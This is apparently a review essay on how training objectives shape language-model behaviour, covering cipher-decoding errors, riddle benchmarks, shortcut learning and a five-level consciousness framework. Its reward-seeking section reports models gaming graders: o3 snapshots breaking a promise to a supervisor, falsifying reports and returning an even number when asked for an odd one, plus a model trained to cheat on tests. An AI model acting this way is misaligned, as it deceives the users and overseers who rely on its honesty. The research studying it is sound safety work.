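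| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | answer is a probable sentence: 97% | answer is improbable: 53% |
| Decode rot-13 | answer is a probable sentence: 51% | answer is improbable: 13% |
| Count the letters in a list | answer is 30: 97% | answer is 29: 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | most common version: 42% | rare version: 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | input is a probable sentence: 21% | input is improbable: 11% |

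To test the prediction about common tasks, they counted how often each of the 25 possible letter shifts appears in a large collection of web pages. The most common were 13 (used in online forums to hide spoilers), 3 (used by Julius Caesar) and 1. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these shifts and under 3% with any of the others. When given one message with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The derivation accounts for this, since a model that can extract almost no information from the coded letters must rely on the second factor, the probability of the text itself, and famous quotations are highly probable.

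McCoy and colleagues measured the models' environment by counting the shifts, as Anderson and Schooler had done with headlines. But the objective alone does not predict the errors, since a perfect next-word predictor would decode every cipher correctly, because the correct decoding is what comes next. To predict errors, McCoy and colleagues must also assume that the network's estimates are imprecise, which is what Simon called a side condition. They also acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable text, and any statistical learner would probably favour common tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence that the training data shaped the models, but weaker evidence about the effect of next-word prediction in particular.

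### Whether the pattern survives in reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early test because its training explicitly rewarded reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, with o1 scoring 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. It reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i", where o1 had more trouble with reverse alphabetical order than with the usual order.

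McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens that o1 used before answering, much as psychologists measure response times. It used far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though it scored nearly the same on both. The researchers concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. This is sensible, but it makes the analysis harder to test. Next-word prediction explains why the effect persisted and training on reasoning explains why it shrank, so almost any intermediate result would have fitted.

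By 2026 the most obvious failures of language models were disappearing. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters. Together they scored 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

Language models still make errors when a familiar pattern leads away from the right answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared trick riddles with questions that look like them but contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the look-alikes, often inventing a clever solution where a plain one would do. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on the riddles (81.3%) but better on the look-alikes (61.6%). This resembles the effect of task frequency, since the look-alikes presumably trigger a way of answering that suits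 a much more common kind of question.

Reasoning does not reliably remove language models' advantage on sentences that describe plausible events. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested nested sentences of a kind that Chomsky considered within speakers' competence but beyond their usual performance. On hard questions about highly nested sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentence described something plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when it did not. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning did not reduce their advantage on them.

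*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), which asked models about the effects of policies, provides the clearest evidence against a simple frequency account. If models mainly repeated what they had read, they should have done best on the most cited studies, but citations made no significant difference. Models were right 39% of the time about one of the best-known cases, in which fines for collecting children late from day care led more parents to come late. Writing out the reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but only by about 5 when the true result was counter-intuitive. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the answer is the expected one, and frequency in text is at most a rough guide to that.

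Researchers can also study the second factor in McCoy and colleagues' formula on its own. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a cipher task in which the coded text contains no evidence for any particular shift, so the shift the model names reflects its prior preference. Researchers can use this task to measure an assumption that they would otherwise infer from the errors it is supposed to explain.

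### What the objective leaves open

A system can satisfy its training objective by pursuing something else. In a 2022 example, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. On the training examples, these shortcuts gave the same results as the intended behaviour, much as Marr's four laws for the cash register fit both addition and the rule with cubes. The difference appears only in new cases, such as a level with the coin on the left.

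This is an objection to any argument that infers what a model is directly from how it was trained. Some sceptics hold that language models merely memorise patterns because their objective is so simple. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this misunderstands both optimisation and cognitive capacity. The coin example supports their reply, because if an objective does not determine what a system learns, a simple objective cannot show that the system learned something simple. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues that harmful biases inevitably result from how such models are currently designed. Showing that they are inevitable requires ruling out every unbiased system that the same design could have produced.

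The objection hardly applies to McCoy and colleagues, who claim less. They predict which cases will be harder for a model, but they don't say that it pursues next-word prediction or that it can never succeed. They compare the errors to human back pain, which biologists trace to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs, without needing to assume that spines have goals. They also accept that the training objective will not explain every property of a language model.

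Another reply is that the later stages of training remove the ambiguity because they reward good answers for being good. But a grader gives the same reward to a model that does what its developers intend and to one that does whatever earns a high score. Engineers could fix the coin problem by moving the coin, but it is hard to design a training example in which seeking a high score fails to earn one. We therefore cannot tell from the history of rewards which of the two models the training produced.

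### Changing what a model believes

Newell's method does not depend on that history. An observer who knows what an agent knows, and sees what it does, can work out which goals would lead to those actions. But several goals may fit the same actions. If the train is both the quickest and the cheapest way to Ana's office, her taking it does not show whether she cares about time or money. An observer could falsely convince her that the fare had tripled while a slow bus remained cheap. If she still took the train, she was probably trying to save time.

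Some researchers ascribe mental states to language models and test the ascriptions on new behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's belief from three ways of asking it for a probability, uses the estimate to predict 13 yes-or-no decisions, and then does the reverse. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits a psychological model of polite speech to see how different training methods change the way a language model balances competing values. Both approaches measure a model's existing beliefs or values without evaluating them.

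In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) intervened, as the devious observer did with Ana. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Treating the study as an application of Newell's method is an interpretation, but both hold the possible goals fixed, change the beliefs, and check which goal the actions follow.

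The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that mentioned the grader's preferences as established facts. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test. The preferences concerned harmless points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents never described what AI models do, so the models had no example to imitate.

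Their first version instilled one preference at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, on learning that a fictional European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would approve of following the law. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed. For a style *f*, the measure is

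grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader favours *f* and the other party opposes it) − (rate of *f* when the grader opposes *f* and the other party favours it)

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, whatever its usual style. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law.

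To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

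The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities with no safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, but their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little. The researchers then tested conflicts over honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could finish only with that tool.

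| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same widening difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives a more obvious example from a late snapshot. When a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model returned 4.

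These results fill a gap in Newell's theory. If a model had the goals of satisfying the grader and serving its developers, a knowledge-level description would not predict what it would do when the two conflicted, which is a case of radical incompleteness. The experiment measures which goal prevails. It also partly answers the worry that nothing could refute a claim about a system's goals, because the researchers set the model's beliefs in advance and could have found no difference in its behavior.

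As with the earlier frameworks, though, wrong results can still be explained away. When the method gave the wrong answer for the model trained to please users, the researchers blamed that model's training, not the measurement. They had reasons, including that the original model already leaned towards the grader, but Newell's observer would likewise have revised the goal and kept the principle of rationality. Another problem is that models do not always use what they know. In early trials, they gave the invented facts correctly when asked but often failed to use them while programming, and recall stayed low on some tasks even with the improved method. A small gap may therefore mean that a model is not pursuing what the grader rewards, or merely that it did not recall the fact.

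The measure in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* cannot separate a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers suggested that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would notice that the documents' claims do not fit the rest of what they know.

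### Five levels for a dispute about consciousness

Researchers still propose new schemes of levels to resolve stalled arguments. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the question of whether AI systems could be conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be them. Its 14 authors, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and several researchers at Google DeepMind, think that proponents of different theories of consciousness talk past one another because each theory places what matters for consciousness at a different level of description.

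Chandaria and colleagues extend Marr's three levels to five, from coarse to fine: what a system does, what it computes, how its physical parts affect one another, how it works as a living body, and how that body engages with its surroundings. A theory that treats consciousness as a kind of computation belongs at the second level, and one that requires a living body belongs at the fourth. For each level, Chandaria and colleagues list indicators that would count as evidence.

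A language model's behaviour is weak evidence that it has feelings, because a system trained to reproduce human conversation will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. People nonetheless readily take what Dennett called the intentional stance towards anything that seems to act sensibly.

Chandaria and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is conscious by averaging the probabilities at each level, weighted by how likely each level is to be the one that matters. Suppose that, on the evidence, a language model has a probability of 0.9 at the level of computation and 0.05 at the level of the living body. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on computation and 10% on the body arrives at 0.82, and someone with the opposite weights arrives at 0.14, although they agree on all the evidence. In the paper's examples, a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, while current language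 models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability.

Chandaria and colleagues also made the links between levels of the hierarchy probabilistic. In a strict version, having the right organisation at a finer level guarantees it at every coarser level. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome are a counterexample, because they are conscious but cannot move or speak, and so lack the behavioural signs that the guarantee requires.

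Some of the early responses came from people with positions in the dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of why physical processes should give rise to experience, commented on a draft, and the authors reworked the part that separates this problem from the question of which systems have which experiences. The authors do not all share every view in the paper. One of them, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, has defended a biological account of consciousness, which the scheme has to include alongside rival accounts. Someone who holds such an account can accept all five levels and still treat the living body as most important, and the scheme supplies no evidence that would change that judgment.
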